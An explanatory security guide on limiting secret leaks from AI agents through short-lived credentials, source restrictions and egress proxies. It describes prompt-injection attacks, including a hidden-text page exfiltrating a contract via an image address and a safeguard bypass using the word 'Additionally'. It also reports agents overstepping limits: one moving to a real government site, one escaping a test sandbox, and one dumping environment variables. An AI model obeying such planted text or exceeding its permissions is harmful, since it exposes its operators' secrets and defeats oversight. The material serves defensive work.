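# Short-lived credentials, IP and location restrictions, and egress proxies as controls on AI agent network traffic

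## How an agent's web traffic carries secrets to outsiders

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as web searches or shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system), and carries them out through tools. Tools are ordinary software that the program can call, such as a search service or a web browser. Companies use agents to research markets, read documents and write code, and give them access to files and accounts for that work.

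Most of this work sends data to computers that the company does not control, and some of that data may be secret. Here, a secret is anything that must not reach outsiders. Many secrets are credentials, which grant access, such as passwords and API keys. An API key is a fixed string that identifies a caller to an online service and usually works until someone revokes it. An access token is a credential that a service issues for a limited time and with stated permissions. Other secrets are confidential information that grants no access, such as the price in an unsigned contract.

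Three controls limit the damage a leak can do. The company can use credentials that expire soon after issue. It can set a source restriction, a rule that makes the receiving service accept a credential only from given network addresses or countries. It can also send the agent's outgoing traffic (egress) through an egress proxy, a server outside the agent's environment that forwards or refuses each request. On a smaller scale, a program called a wrapper can check or change the calls to a single tool, such as web search. How much any of these helps depends on which secret leaks, which part of a request carries it, and why it leaks.

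### An example company

The example throughout is a small company that writes stock-keeping software for shops and runs one agent, for research and coding, on its own server. The agent holds a token for the code repository, the online service where the company keeps its source code, and an API key for the language model, which another firm, the model company, runs on its own computers. A further supplier provides the agent's web-search tool. The agent can also open the company's documents, including a confidential draft contract with a retail chain that states a price per shop and a penalty for late delivery.

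This is an ordinary arrangement. The staff ask the agent to fix a bug or check whether the contract's penalty clause is harsher than normal, and both jobs need the internet.

### From the model's choice to the outside server

The agent's program sends the question about the penalty clause to the model company, along with some standing instructions. The text available to the model at one time is called its context window, which at this point holds only the instructions and the question. The model's reply names a tool to use to open the contract. The program opens the file, adds its contents to the context window and sends everything in the window to the model company.

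The contract has now left the company's server, before any search has taken place. Agent programs commonly resend the context at every step because the model keeps nothing between calls. If a file in that context contains a password, the program therefore sends the password to the model company repeatedly, until the session ends or the program trims the text.

Next the model chooses a search. The program hands the query to the search tool, which turns it into a web request. First comes the name lookup: the server asks the domain name system, the internet's directory, for the numerical IP address that belongs to the search service's name. Then it opens an encrypted connection to that address and sends something like this:

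```
POST /v1/search?lang=en
Host: search.example
Authorization: Bearer 9f2c...

{"query": "usual late delivery penalty retail software contract"}
```

The top line contains the part of the web address after the server's name. The next two lines are headers, which are labelled pieces of information about the request. One of them contains the credential that the search service requires. The text in braces is the request body. The search service returns a list of pages, which the program adds to the context window, and the model chooses a page to open. The cycle then repeats with a different server, which could belong to anyone.

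Encryption protects a request only in transit. The receiving server decrypts the request and can read and keep all of it, so a secret sent to the wrong recipient has leaked even if the connection was encrypted.

### The places where a secret can sit

A trade article on DZone about leaks from coding agents lists four places to check in outgoing traffic: the web address, the domain name lookup, the headers and the request body. Search queries and text sent to the model provider travel inside an address or a body, but they deserve separate attention because they leave through services that the company using the agent has chosen to allow.

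| Place | In the example | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Search query | The retail chain's name and the penalty rate, as search words | The search service, and any firm to which it passes queries |
| Web address | A page address that ends with a sentence from the contract | The site's owner, often in routine access logs |
| Header | The repository token, on the line that identifies the caller | The server that receives the request |
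| Request body | The whole contract, uploaded to an online file converter | The server that receives the request |
| Name lookup | An invented host name whose first part spells out the model API key in coded form | The operators of the name servers that handle the lookup |
| Text sent to the model company | Everything the agent has read in the session | The model company |

Headers carry credentials by design. A command in GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* fetches a project's closed issues from GitLab, a code-repository service, and puts the repository token in a header named PRIVATE-TOKEN, which is the proper use of the token. Sending the same header to any other server would leak the token, so a filter that looks for tokens in headers also has to check whether each token is allowed to go to that server. According to DZone, the weakness of header scanning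 is false alarms on legitimate use.

The name lookup is the easiest place to overlook because it happens before the web request. Anyone who owns a domain can run its name server, which receives the full host name being looked up, including any text in front of the domain. If that text contains a secret, the domain's owner can receive it even if the web request is then blocked. It therefore matters whether a scanner examines traffic before or after the lookup, and DZone notes that products differ on this.

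Search queries pose a different problem, because a useful query has to reveal something about the task. A brief search turned up no published case of an agent putting a password or key into a search query. The nearest documented case involves private text. In September 2025, website owners began to find long, personal messages in Google Search Console, which lists the searches for which a site appeared in Google's results. According to heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*, the consultant Jason Packer counted about 200 such entries, all beginning with a ChatGPT web address. Packer suspects that the software that should have reduced each prompt to a few search terms used the whole prompt instead. He does not claim complete certainty, and OpenAI did not confirm his account, though it said it had fixed an error that briefly affected a small number of queries.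 TechSpot explains that Google had split the address into the words "openai", "index" and "chatgpt". If Packer is right, Google received the prompts, and so did the owners of unrelated sites that ranked well for those words.

Short, sensible web queries can reveal a secret when someone reads them together. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,001 research tasks, most of which chain questions about a company's internal documents to questions about public web pages, so that the answer to one question supplies a term the agent needs for the next. A second language model played the eavesdropper. It saw only the agent's web queries, in order, and tried to infer what the agent was researching, answer specific private questions, and state true facts about the company unprompted. In one example, an agent searches twice for the 2020 growth in online traffic of a grocer called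 Lee's Market, then sends a query containing the figure 15%. No single query states the fact, but the eavesdropper can conclude that Lee's online traffic grew by 15%.

All six open models that Gurung and colleagues first tested leaked frequently. For one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the eavesdropper recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of runs. Training a model only to do better at the research made the leakage worse, plausibly because a more specific query finds a better page. These rates do not carry over to an ordinary office, because the company documents were synthetic, the tasks deliberately made web queries depend on private facts, and the eavesdropper saw every query. Gurung and colleagues call this setting a stress test. Queries can still leak private facts in the same way in an ordinary office. The operator of the example company's search service could see a query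 about late-delivery penalties, then one about the retail chain's payment record, and infer who is negotiating with whom.

The last and largest flow is the text sent to the model company, which people are least likely to think of as a leak. A researcher tested Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, with canaries, which are fake secrets that reveal a leak when they appear in traffic. When the agent read a file of secrets, the planted API key and database password appeared word for word in the request to the model, according to the security vendor Penligent. The agent's software also uploaded the code repository to a storage address, including its full history and a file that the researcher had told the agent not to open. Live in the Future points out that this upload ran independently of anything the model did, and that old versions of a repository often contain credentials that a developer committed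 by mistake and later removed. The traffic to watch therefore includes what the agent's software sends on its own.

A case from November 2026 shows the same flow in a company. NordLayer, a network-security software vendor, observed a quality-assurance engineer who had asked a coding agent to review proposed software changes. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, the project's instructions pointed the agent to a repository token in a configuration file. The same file held production passwords, a token for the human-resources system and credentials for a business-intelligence service. The agent read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents went to an outside AI service.

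NordLayer is the only source for this incident. It sells the kind of products that would catch such a leak, TechRadar adds no independent check, and the account mentions no misuse of the passwords. The account is still easy to believe because the leak required no attacker and no unusual destination. The task needed one token, but reading the file sent all the others along with it. An allowlist (a list of the only destinations a proxy permits) would not have stopped any of this if it included the AI service, as it must for the agent to work.

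### Accident, prompt injection and overstepping

The NordLayer leak began as an accident. The engineer wanted the changes reviewed, and the agent followed the project's instructions. An accidental leak can also start with a person's click. In Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, a developer can approve a command and choose not to be asked again. The program then saves the exact command, including any token in it, in a settings file. GitLab explains that the program keeps this file out of version control only on the developer's own laptop. Elsewhere, the file can be published with the rest of the code. GitLab cites the security firm Apiiro, which in early November 2026 reported 104,185 copies of this file in public repositories. About 1% of them (1,122) held at least one secret. Hundreds more secrets remained only in the history of deleted files.

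In prompt injection, an adversary plants text in a page, file or message that the agent reads and follows as an instruction. This works because the staff's question, the contract and the words of any page the agent opens all reach the model as text in the same context window, and the model has no dependable way to tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's. Suppose the example agent opens a page about penalty clauses that contains an instruction, perhaps in white type on a white background, to load a picture from the page author's server and add the contract's text to the end of the picture's address. If the agent obeys, the author can read the contract in the server's access log.

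In the third case, the agent meets an obstacle and exceeds its instructions to get around it, without anybody having planted anything. In Anthropic's internal tests, a model was filling in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy did not work, the model moved to the real US State Department website. This led to twenty incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega*. The State Department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic explained that its agents may look for alternative routes when something blocks them, especially if their instructions are ambiguous. In a far more serious case described by Scientific American, an OpenAI agent left a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

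One incident can mix these causes. Later in the NordLayer case, the agent opened a fresh copy of the project that lacked the configuration file. Instead of stopping, it printed all the computer's environment variables, the named values that an operating system keeps for its programs, which exposed further passwords. People also overstep, sometimes with an agent's help. NordLayer also saw an employee whose agent could not reach the company's internal documentation through the official connection. The employee asked whether a newly created API token would provide another way in, and it did.

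Outsiders often cannot tell which cause was responsible. On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude Code account to a sensitive system on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified information. *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes what WIRED's unnamed sources said. The contractor gave the agent login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. The agent ran there for two months with administrative access, and it appears to have sent credentials, passwords and a map of the network to a third-party website, which WIRED did not identify.

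The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had flagged that website as high risk because a flaw there could let attackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials through prompt injection. But International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* notes that no public evidence shows anyone exploited the flaw in this incident, and the agent may simply have used the site for its work.

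On the public record, the leak remains a serious but disputed allegation from anonymous sources. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit, but it has not named the investigators or made clear whether the denial covers the connection and the transmission themselves. The Defense Department does not comment on the status of its networks. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* calls the leak of the login credentials confirmed, a stronger claim than the other reports make.

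A control on traffic acts on a request whatever its cause, but the cause affects how hard the request is to recognise. A secret that leaves by accident is usually in plain form, so a filter can match it, but a hostile page can tell the agent to scramble the secret first or send it in pieces. An agent that oversteps may try another route when a request is refused, so blocking one tool does little if another can reach the same server.

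### What a company can undo after a leak

If the Pentagon leak had happened as WIRED's sources describe it, it would have involved two kinds of secret, which differ in how well the damage can be contained. The contractor's password is a credential, so an administrator can revoke it, which means making it invalid before it would have expired. The copy on the third-party site then stops working. Revocation limits the harm to what an intruder did after the leak and before the password was revoked. That can still be a great deal, and the intruder keeps any data already copied.

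Once a network map leaks, nobody can revoke it. International Business Times UK reports that Matt Triner, the founder of an IT consultancy, told reporters such a map could help an attacker pick out important machines and understand how systems connect. The Pentagon could in principle rearrange its network until the map was out of date, at enormous cost, but most private information has no such remedy. The people whose ChatGPT prompts turned up in Search Console could not remove them, TechSpot notes, and any site owner whose page had ranked for the right words could keep reading them. Private information can also gain value as it accumulates. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the National Security Agency, warned in connection with the Accenture report that details which look unclassified one by one can together reveal something classified. Gurung and colleagues measured the same effect in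 search queries.

This difference determines which controls can help protect which secret. If the example company's repository token expires an hour after issue, someone who finds it the next day can't use it, even if nobody remembered to revoke it. A source restriction stops the token from working on a stranger's computer even within that hour. Neither control protects the contract, which an outsider who has a copy can read at any time and from any country. Only the proxy or wrapper can help there, because it acts before the text reaches its destination. It can block requests by destination and, where it can see inside them, by content, whether that is a token or a paragraph about late delivery.

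## Listing the agent's secrets and choosing a control for each

Before choosing controls, a company needs to list every secret the agent can reach. The list has to include credentials that the agent's tasks never call for, because the agent can leak them too. Okta's *Phishing the agent* (2026) describes a test in which a mock website had a form with a field for an email address. The agent disclosed its whole credential store, including a password, an API key and a token for the code-repository service GitHub. Okta sells identity-management software, and the agent ran on a model without the usual safety restrictions, so other agents may disclose less.

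### Making the list

An employee should compile the list without the agent's help, because the model company receives every secret the agent reads. By working under the agent's own account on the server, the employee can open exactly the files that the agent can. The places to search are:

1. Configuration files, including `.env` files (plain-text settings for a program), the folders where cloud tools keep their keys, and the files that connect the agent to its tools.
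2. Environment variables. In Bash, a common command shell, `compgen -e` prints their names without their values.
3. Instruction files, which tell a coding agent how a project works, and memory files, in which some agents save notes between sessions.
4. Tool output, logs and the shell's history of past commands.
5. Open sessions, such as a browser already logged in to an account, and keys for remote login to other machines.
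6. Documents and source code, including old versions in the repository.

GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells secret-scanning software, found 24,008 different secrets on public GitHub in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. It verified that 2,117 were valid. GitGuardian also analysed 6,943 machines infected in an attack called Shai-Hulud 2 and found 33,185 different secrets, or about five per machine. Most of the machines were automated build servers, so these need to be searched as well as desktops.

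Environment variables are easy to overlook because a program normally passes them on to any program it starts. In June 2026 the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, that exposed credentials this way. According to GitGuardian, a developer only had to open a hostile project for the assistant to start a program named in the project's configuration file, and that program inherited the developer's live cloud credentials. Amazon has since fixed the flaw.

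For each credential, the employee records what it permits, when it expires, where it works from and who can revoke it. The list should include the credential's name and location but not its value, so that someone who steals the list doesn't also get the credentials. At the example company, the employee might record that the repository token can read and change every repository, never expires, works from anywhere and can be revoked only by the lead developer. The company can fix all four problems. The last is more serious than it may appear, since GitGuardian reports that 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

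"What it permits" should include how much money the credential can spend. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported the theft of a model API key in March 2026. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server when a software fault silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, told an agent to reveal its key, and used the key for three weeks. The attacker consumed credits worth about $600,000, which the model developer had given to METR for free.

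METR sorts its data and credentials into four levels of sensitivity. This key was in the second lowest because it gave access only to public models, but it could still be used to run up an enormous bill. METR could not set a spending limit on the key, and its own heavy use of models helped to hide the theft. METR has since added spending alerts where possible, shortened the life of its credentials and reduced some permissions.

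### What studies found in skills and instruction files

Tool output deserves a closer search for secrets than most people would give it. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that an agent can load for a particular job. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, as of 12 February 2026. Automated searches for credential handling narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates.

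The researchers ran each candidate skill with Claude Code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. They supplied fake credentials with a marker unique to that skill, so they could trace any leak. They ran each skill three times on its advertised job and three times with a hostile instruction hidden in the material it processed. Three reviewers then studied the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and confirmed problems in 520. The problems were malicious in 83 skills and careless in the other 437.

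Of the 437 careless skills, 352 (80.5%) had a fault labeled "information exposure" in the study. Typically, the developer had added a line of code to print a token on screen during testing and never removed it. In ordinary software, only the person at the keyboard would see the token, but an agent program copies printed output into the context window. These 352 skills are about 2% of the whole sample.

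A token that a skill prints goes first to the model company and reaches a stranger only through a further step, such as a hostile web page. All the skills studied came from one marketplace, and the detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript. When listing the agent's secrets, it is worth running every installed skill with a fake key and reading what it prints.

The study also counted 107 skills, some of them among the same 352, that had a credential carelessly written into their files. Radware's *The New .env* reports a similar problem in instruction files. A search of about 100,000 of them in public GitHub projects found about 100 working-grade credentials for outside services and about 300 of lower value, such as passwords for test systems. Radware's researchers used a broad text search, had a language model sort the hits, and reviewed by hand every finding the model marked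 as real. Radware has an interest in the result because it sells a product that monitors sensitive information inside agents.

Radware tested whether keys still worked when the issuing service offered a free and harmless way to check, and 60% of the keys it tested did. Radware does not say how many keys it tested, so the percentage may be based on only a few dozen. It calls its totals lower bounds because GitHub's search is incomplete, the researchers capped the sample for each file type, and their text search could miss some formats. The nine file types they searched also excluded CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which Claude Code and several other coding agents read.

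About one file in a thousand held a high-value credential, which is rare, but the search takes little effort. In two-thirds of the affected projects the key appeared in no other documentation, so a company that checks only its setup guides would miss it. People had typed in most of the keys themselves, apparently to get the agent working. Radware adds that some agents copy a key from a conversation into a memory file, where it remains after the session.

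### Running the agent with a proxy that only logs

After listing the secrets that could leak, the company learns where they could go by running the agent through a proxy that forwards and logs every request. The proxy blocks nothing during this trial, so the agent should use fake credentials and invented documents wherever it can. It still needs a token for a practice repository and a working model API key, for which the company can issue a separate key with a low spending limit.

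The test set-up that Chen and colleagues built is a good pattern to copy. They put a marker in each fake credential, captured network traffic as well as printed output, and repeated each run because an agent may act differently on the same task. Their limit of 120 seconds per run is too short here, however, since a nightly upload or a weekly update check would never show up. A week or two of ordinary jobs would catch more. An extract from the example company's log might look like this:

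```
time      destination              sent
09:14:02  api.model.example      184 kB
09:14:09  search.example           1 kB
09:14:11  contract-tips.example    1 kB
09:14:30  stats.agent.example     62 kB
```

The first two destinations are the model company and the search service. The third is a page the model chose to open. A research agent will open hundreds of these, nearly all different, so a short allowlist will suit the agent's fixed services but not its web reading. The last line needs an explanation because the agent's own software sent 62 kB to its maker, which could be a crash report or, as in the Grok Build case, part of the source code.

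A simple log like this records destinations and sizes but not the encrypted contents. It can also miss traffic, because some programs ignore the proxy setting and connect directly. The employee should compare the log with a record of all traffic leaving the server, including name lookups. Any connection that appears only in the second record bypassed the proxy.

Someone has to give a reason for each logged destination before it goes on the allowlist, because the log also includes anything the agent did wrong during the trial.

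### Removing secrets and narrowing permissions first

Once both lists are complete, the company should shorten them before choosing controls. Deleting a credential closes every route by which it could leak, whereas each of the three controls covers only some routes and needs upkeep.

Narrow permissions also help when no credential leaks. GitGuardian describes an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows that researchers at Noma Labs disclosed in July 2026. The researchers posted a message in a public repository with instructions to fetch information from the organisation's other repositories. The agent read a file in a private repository and published its contents as a comment. GitHub's safeguards failed once the researchers added the word "Additionally" to the instructions.

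An expiry time or a source restriction would not have stopped this attack, because the agent was using valid credentials from its usual location. An allowlist would not have stopped it either, because the text went to GitHub, which the agent had to reach. If the agent had been unable to read private repositories, the attack would not have leaked any private text.

The example company can replace its all-purpose repository token with one that only allows reading the repository in use, and issue a second token for uploading code when a job requires it. It can move the draft contract out of the agent's reach. To ask about the penalty clause, staff can paste it in without the retail chain's name. The model company would still see the penalty rate, but not who is negotiating it.

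Narrowing one credential can backfire if the agent can still reach stronger ones. In the NordLayer case, the agent printed all the environment variables after it failed to find its usual configuration file. The company should therefore remove spare credentials before it narrows the one the agent normally uses.

### Official guidance on credentials and traffic

Government advice on agents also emphasises permissions. The fullest text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, which helped write it, announced it on 1 May. The guidance recommends limiting access to the exact resources, operations and times that a task needs. It also recommends replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job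 is complete, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use.

The agencies recommend human review or approval for actions where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as network egress. They warn that an incomplete or outdated allowlist can give an agent more access than intended. They make no recommendation to restrict credentials by network address or country. Their broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which would keep the example agent away from the contract.

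The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) goes into more detail on networks in its interim advice. It published the advice on 20 August 2026 and intends to replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In a fuller account, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, Turner reports that the NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity and credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. The NCSC also suggests that a proxy can add credentials to requests so that the agent never holds them.

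The NCSC advises organisations to deny all network access by default where possible and permit only the connections the agent requires. It describes four levels of restriction, from unrestricted access to no outside network, with the model running locally. Where an allowlist gives too little control, a proxy can hold any communication that falls outside the agreed limits until a person approves it. For a research agent, this is more workable than approving every outgoing request, because staff would soon start approving requests out of habit.

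NIST, the US standards institute, is still preparing guidance specific to agents. Its project page lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among the proposed uses for a series of overlays, which adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. The joint guidance illustrates its advice with invented scenarios and contains no measurements of how much each measure reduces leaks, so it is best read as the considered judgement of experienced agencies.

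### A control for each secret

The table shows how the three controls apply to the secrets left on the example company's list after the clean-up. It lists revocation where an old credential may still be in circulation.

| Secret | Possible leak | Control that limits it | Damage that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository token | The agent sends it to the wrong site, or a skill prints it | Short lifetime; source restriction to the company's server | Misuse from that server until expiry; code already copied |
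| Model API key | A configuration file redirects the agent's requests to a stranger's server | Proxy allowlist; source restriction if the model company offers one | Charges up to the spending limit if the key escapes by another route |
| Search-service credential | A tool prints it in an error message | Source restriction; a wrapper that keeps it from the agent | Searches at the company's expense until revocation |
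| Source code | The agent's software uploads it, or the agent posts it in public | Proxy allowlist | Publication through the repository service, which the allowlist has to permit |
| Contract clause pasted in by staff | The agent repeats it in a search or a web address | Wrapper on search; proxy that inspects content | The model company's copy; facts that outsiders infer from several queries |
| Old password in the repository's history | Someone finds it in a published copy | Revocation | Anything an intruder did before revocation |

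The leak described for the model API key was possible in Claude Code. Check Point Research disclosed in February 2026 that a hostile project could change where the program sent its model requests. GitGuardian explains that the program then sent the developer's key to the attacker's server before asking whether the developer trusted the project. Anthropic had fixed the flaw before the disclosure. An allowlist that named only the real model company would have blocked those requests, while a short lifetime would only have limited how long the attacker could use the key.

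## Setting how long a credential lives

A credential's lifetime is the time from its issue to its expiry. A short lifetime limits how long a leaked copy can be used, but the agent then needs new credentials often, and replacing them by hand every hour is impractical. The agent's program has to fetch them itself, so it needs a way to prove that it is entitled to them. If the proof is a permanent password, a thief can steal the password instead.

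### Exchanging proof of identity for a token

Workload identity federation avoids the permanent password. A workload is a running program, here the agent's program, and the platform that runs it vouches for it. A cloud provider, for instance, has records of which customer rents each machine. It can give a program on that machine a signed statement of identity in a format called a JSON Web Token (JWT). OpenID Connect, a widely used standard, sets out what the statement contains and how other companies can check the signature. The JWT for the example company's agent might contain these fields, with the times written out for readability:

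```
iss   https://identity.cloud.example   who signed the statement
sub   stock-software/research-agent    which program it describes
aud   https://api.model.example        which service it is meant for
iat   12:00                            when the platform issued it
exp   12:10                            when it expires
```

An administrator first has to tell the receiving service what to accept. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the preparation for its own model service. The administrator registers the platform as a trusted issuer, creates a service account (a named identity for a program, with no password of its own), and writes a rule that sets which JWTs may act as that account. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes nearly the same arrangement under other names. After that, each exchange goes as follows:

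1. The platform gives the agent's program a fresh JWT, often by writing it to a file.
2. The program sends the JWT to the model company's token service.
3. The token service checks the signature, the issuer, the intended recipient and the expiry time, and compares the other fields with the rule.
4. If everything matches, the token service returns an access token for the service account.
5. The program attaches the access token to each model request, and repeats the exchange shortly before the token expires.

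The platform signs with a private key it does not share, and the model company needs only the matching public key to check the signature. The customer therefore has no permanent model key to store or lose.

The rule that decides which jobs can obtain a token matters as much as the token's lifetime. OpenAI allows a condition to end in a wildcard, so `repo:example/*` accepts a job from any repository the organisation owns, and a forgotten test script in one of them could obtain a model token. Anthropic also warns that the exchange is only as secure as the platform that signs the JWT. Someone who took over the example company's cloud account could get valid JWTs for their own program.

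Anthropic lets administrators choose a token lifetime from 60 seconds to 24 hours, with a default of one hour, but the token can last no longer than twice the time left on the JWT or 60 seconds, whichever is longer. OpenAI's tokens last at most an hour and never outlive the JWT, according to its *Workload identity token exchange*. If a JWT has ten minutes left, the Anthropic token can last at most twenty minutes and the OpenAI token at most ten.

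Cloud providers run similar token services for their own storage and computing. Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent that works in channels on the chat service Slack, can use one to reach a customer's files on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. Anthropic is the platform that vouches for the agent, and its *Limits for federated cloud access* lists a ten-minute lifetime for the agent's signed identity token. AWS checks the token and returns one-hour credentials for a role, a named set of permissions.

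All this requires a platform that can confirm the program's identity. A machine rented from AWS has one, and so does a job in GitHub's build service, which can request a JWT if it is set up according to OpenAI's *GitHub Actions* instructions and has permission to make the request. A server in the example company's own office has no such platform, but the company could run SPIRE, free software that checks what is running on a machine and issues it a short-lived identity under the SPIFFE standard. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the payments company Block uses SPIFFE in production as part of a larger system, and the secret store HashiCorp Vault now accepts SPIFFE identities directly, so a program needs no separate password to open the store.

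SPIRE works only where the company knows and controls the machines. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as a serious obstacle for agents that work across several organisations' systems, because no organisation can inspect the others' machines. The obstacle is smaller for the example agent, which stays on one server, but a firm of this size would probably find it easier to move the agent to a rented cloud machine than to maintain an identity system.

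### Expiry and revocation

A credential expires without anyone having to act. The receiving service compares the time in the token with its own clock and refuses the request if the token has expired. Revocation requires someone to notice a leak and a service that can look up whether a particular credential is still valid.

An ordinary API key has an entry in the service's database, and deleting the entry disables the key. Many short-lived tokens have no such entry, so the service checks the signature and expiry time and accepts the token without contacting the issuer. Checking for cancelled tokens would require a lookup on every request, so providers often rely on a short life instead. Google Cloud's *Token types* shows how much the approach varies within a single provider.

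| Credential | Usual lifetime | What an administrator can do before expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Google token for a human user | 1 hour | Revoke it |
| Google token for a service account | 1 hour, adjustable from 5 minutes to 12 hours | Cannot revoke it |
| Google token for an agent identity | 1 hour | Cannot revoke it |
| AWS temporary credentials for a role | 1 hour, adjustable up to 12 hours | Cannot revoke them, but can deny the role's permissions |
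| Anthropic model token from an exchange | 1 hour, adjustable from 1 minute to 24 hours | Archive the rule, which stops new tokens only |

An administrator can misunderstand the last row. According to Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule*, archiving a rule stops new exchanges at once, but tokens already issued stay valid until they expire. If the company has set the lifetime to 24 hours and the administrator archives the rule soon after a token is issued, someone who stole that token can still use it for most of a day.

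AWS's temporary credentials stay valid until they expire, but AWS checks what they permit at every request, as its *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains. An administrator can therefore cut off access early by attaching a policy that denies everything to anyone who took on the role before a given moment. However, an accepted answer on AWS's user forum, *AWS CLI STS logout*, confirms that nobody can cut off one session of a role and leave the others running. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* adds that the denial doesn't apply to anyone who takes on the role afterwards. Legitimate programs can resume work by requesting new credentials, but an intruder who is still on the machine can also request them.

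The example company's agent therefore needs a role or service account that nothing else uses. Otherwise, an employee who wants to shut out a thief also has to shut down the shop software, and may hesitate. OpenAI likewise recommends a separate identity for each application.

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) finds that A2A, one of the best-known protocols agents use to exchange tasks, does not enforce expiry on its tokens, so a stolen token could work across many interactions. If the example agent ever works with a supplier's agent, someone should check the expiry time on a real token instead of trusting that the protocol sets one.

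### Credentials that can issue new ones

A short token lifetime gives little protection if the agent's environment also contains something that can produce new tokens. The most common example is a refresh token, which a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Google's refresh tokens for human users can remain valid until the user withdraws permission, although some have a session limit. Google Cloud ties each refresh token to the program it was issued to, so a thief also needs that program's ID and password. If a server stores all three in one configuration file, a thief who reads that file gets them all.

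Leaking a signing key is worse than leaking a single token. Google lets a program that holds a service account's private key sign its own JWTs, each valid for up to an hour, so anyone with a copy of the key can keep signing new ones until an administrator disables the key.

Federation leaves much less to steal, but the agent's program can still read the JWT, so a hostile page might get the agent to read it too. Until the JWT expires, an outsider who has it can try to exchange it for an access token. OpenAI issues no refresh token after an exchange, so the outsider is locked out when the JWT expires. This is a good reason to keep the JWT's lifetime short and to store its file where the agent's shell commands cannot reach it.

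Attackers do target the systems that issue credentials. In early May 2026, hackers began a sustained campaign against METR, which had had a model key stolen in March. They appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to the newest models. Among other methods, they tried to obtain tokens directly from METR's login systems. METR found no sign that they reached any non-public data.

An agent with access to a cloud account may also be able to request new credentials through the account's ordinary services. Claude Tag therefore sends its Google Cloud traffic through a proxy that by default refuses requests for new credentials. Anthropic's documentation lists several dozen refused services, including some for scheduling tasks and building software, which could be indirect routes to new credentials. Anthropic calls the block "best effort" and advises customers to restrict the account's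 permissions as well.

A company can lose the benefit of short-lived tokens by leaving an old API key in place. Anthropic's software libraries check the environment variables for an API key before they try federation. If the old key is still there, the program keeps using it without any warning, and the company wrongly believes it has switched to short-lived tokens. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses federation when both are present. For its own service, Anthropic recommends setting up federation alongside the old key, removing the key from every place that supplies it, running a status command to see which credential the program now uses, and only then revoking the key.

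### The chance of abuse before expiry

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much a shorter lifetime helps. Suppose a token with lifetime *L* leaks at a random moment in that lifetime, and the delay between the leak and the first abuse follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*. This means that if a thief has not yet used the token, the chance that they will use it in the next minute is the same however long ago it leaked.

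If the token has time *u* left when it leaks, the chance that somebody abuses it before it expires is 1 − e^(−u/m). Since the leak is equally likely at any moment, *u* is equally likely to have any value from zero to *L*. Averaging over all those values gives

```
P(abuse before expiry) = 1 − (m/L) × (1 − e^(−L/m))
```

With an assumed *m* of 60 minutes, the chance is about 12% for a 15-minute token, 37% for a one-hour token and 96% for a 24-hour token.

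When the lifetime is much shorter than the thief's delay, the formula gives a chance of roughly *L*/2*m*, so halving the lifetime halves the risk. When the lifetime is much longer than the delay, the chance is roughly 1 − *m*/*L*, which is close to certainty, and halving the lifetime hardly changes it. Cutting a token's lifetime from 24 hours to 12 therefore does very little against a thief who typically acts within the hour.

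Assuming that the theft happens at a random moment can also understate the risk. An attacker who can choose when to steal a token will do it just after the token is issued, when its whole lifetime is left. The chance is then 1 − e^(−L/m), or 63% instead of 37% for the one-hour token.

### How quickly thieves use leaked keys

The 60 minutes is an assumption, and researchers have tried to measure the real delay with honeypots, which are decoys that attract attackers. The shortest delays are for keys on GitHub, which automated programs search constantly. Kaduri and Braun's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* (2023) describes a planted key that somebody used after two minutes. IT Brew's *Honeypot finds cryptojackers moving fast* (2023) reports that the security firm Palo Alto Networks found attackers took less than five minutes to pick up AWS credentials from GitHub. An undated test by Comparitech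 recorded a delay of one minute.

The delay is longer on some other sites. The security firm Clutch planted AWS keys on a range of sites, and Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports that attackers exploited the keys on GitHub and the software library Docker Hub within minutes, but took several hours to exploit those on PyPI, a library of Python packages. A researcher at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, also saw attempts to use keys on GitHub within minutes, while some keys placed elsewhere went untested for days.

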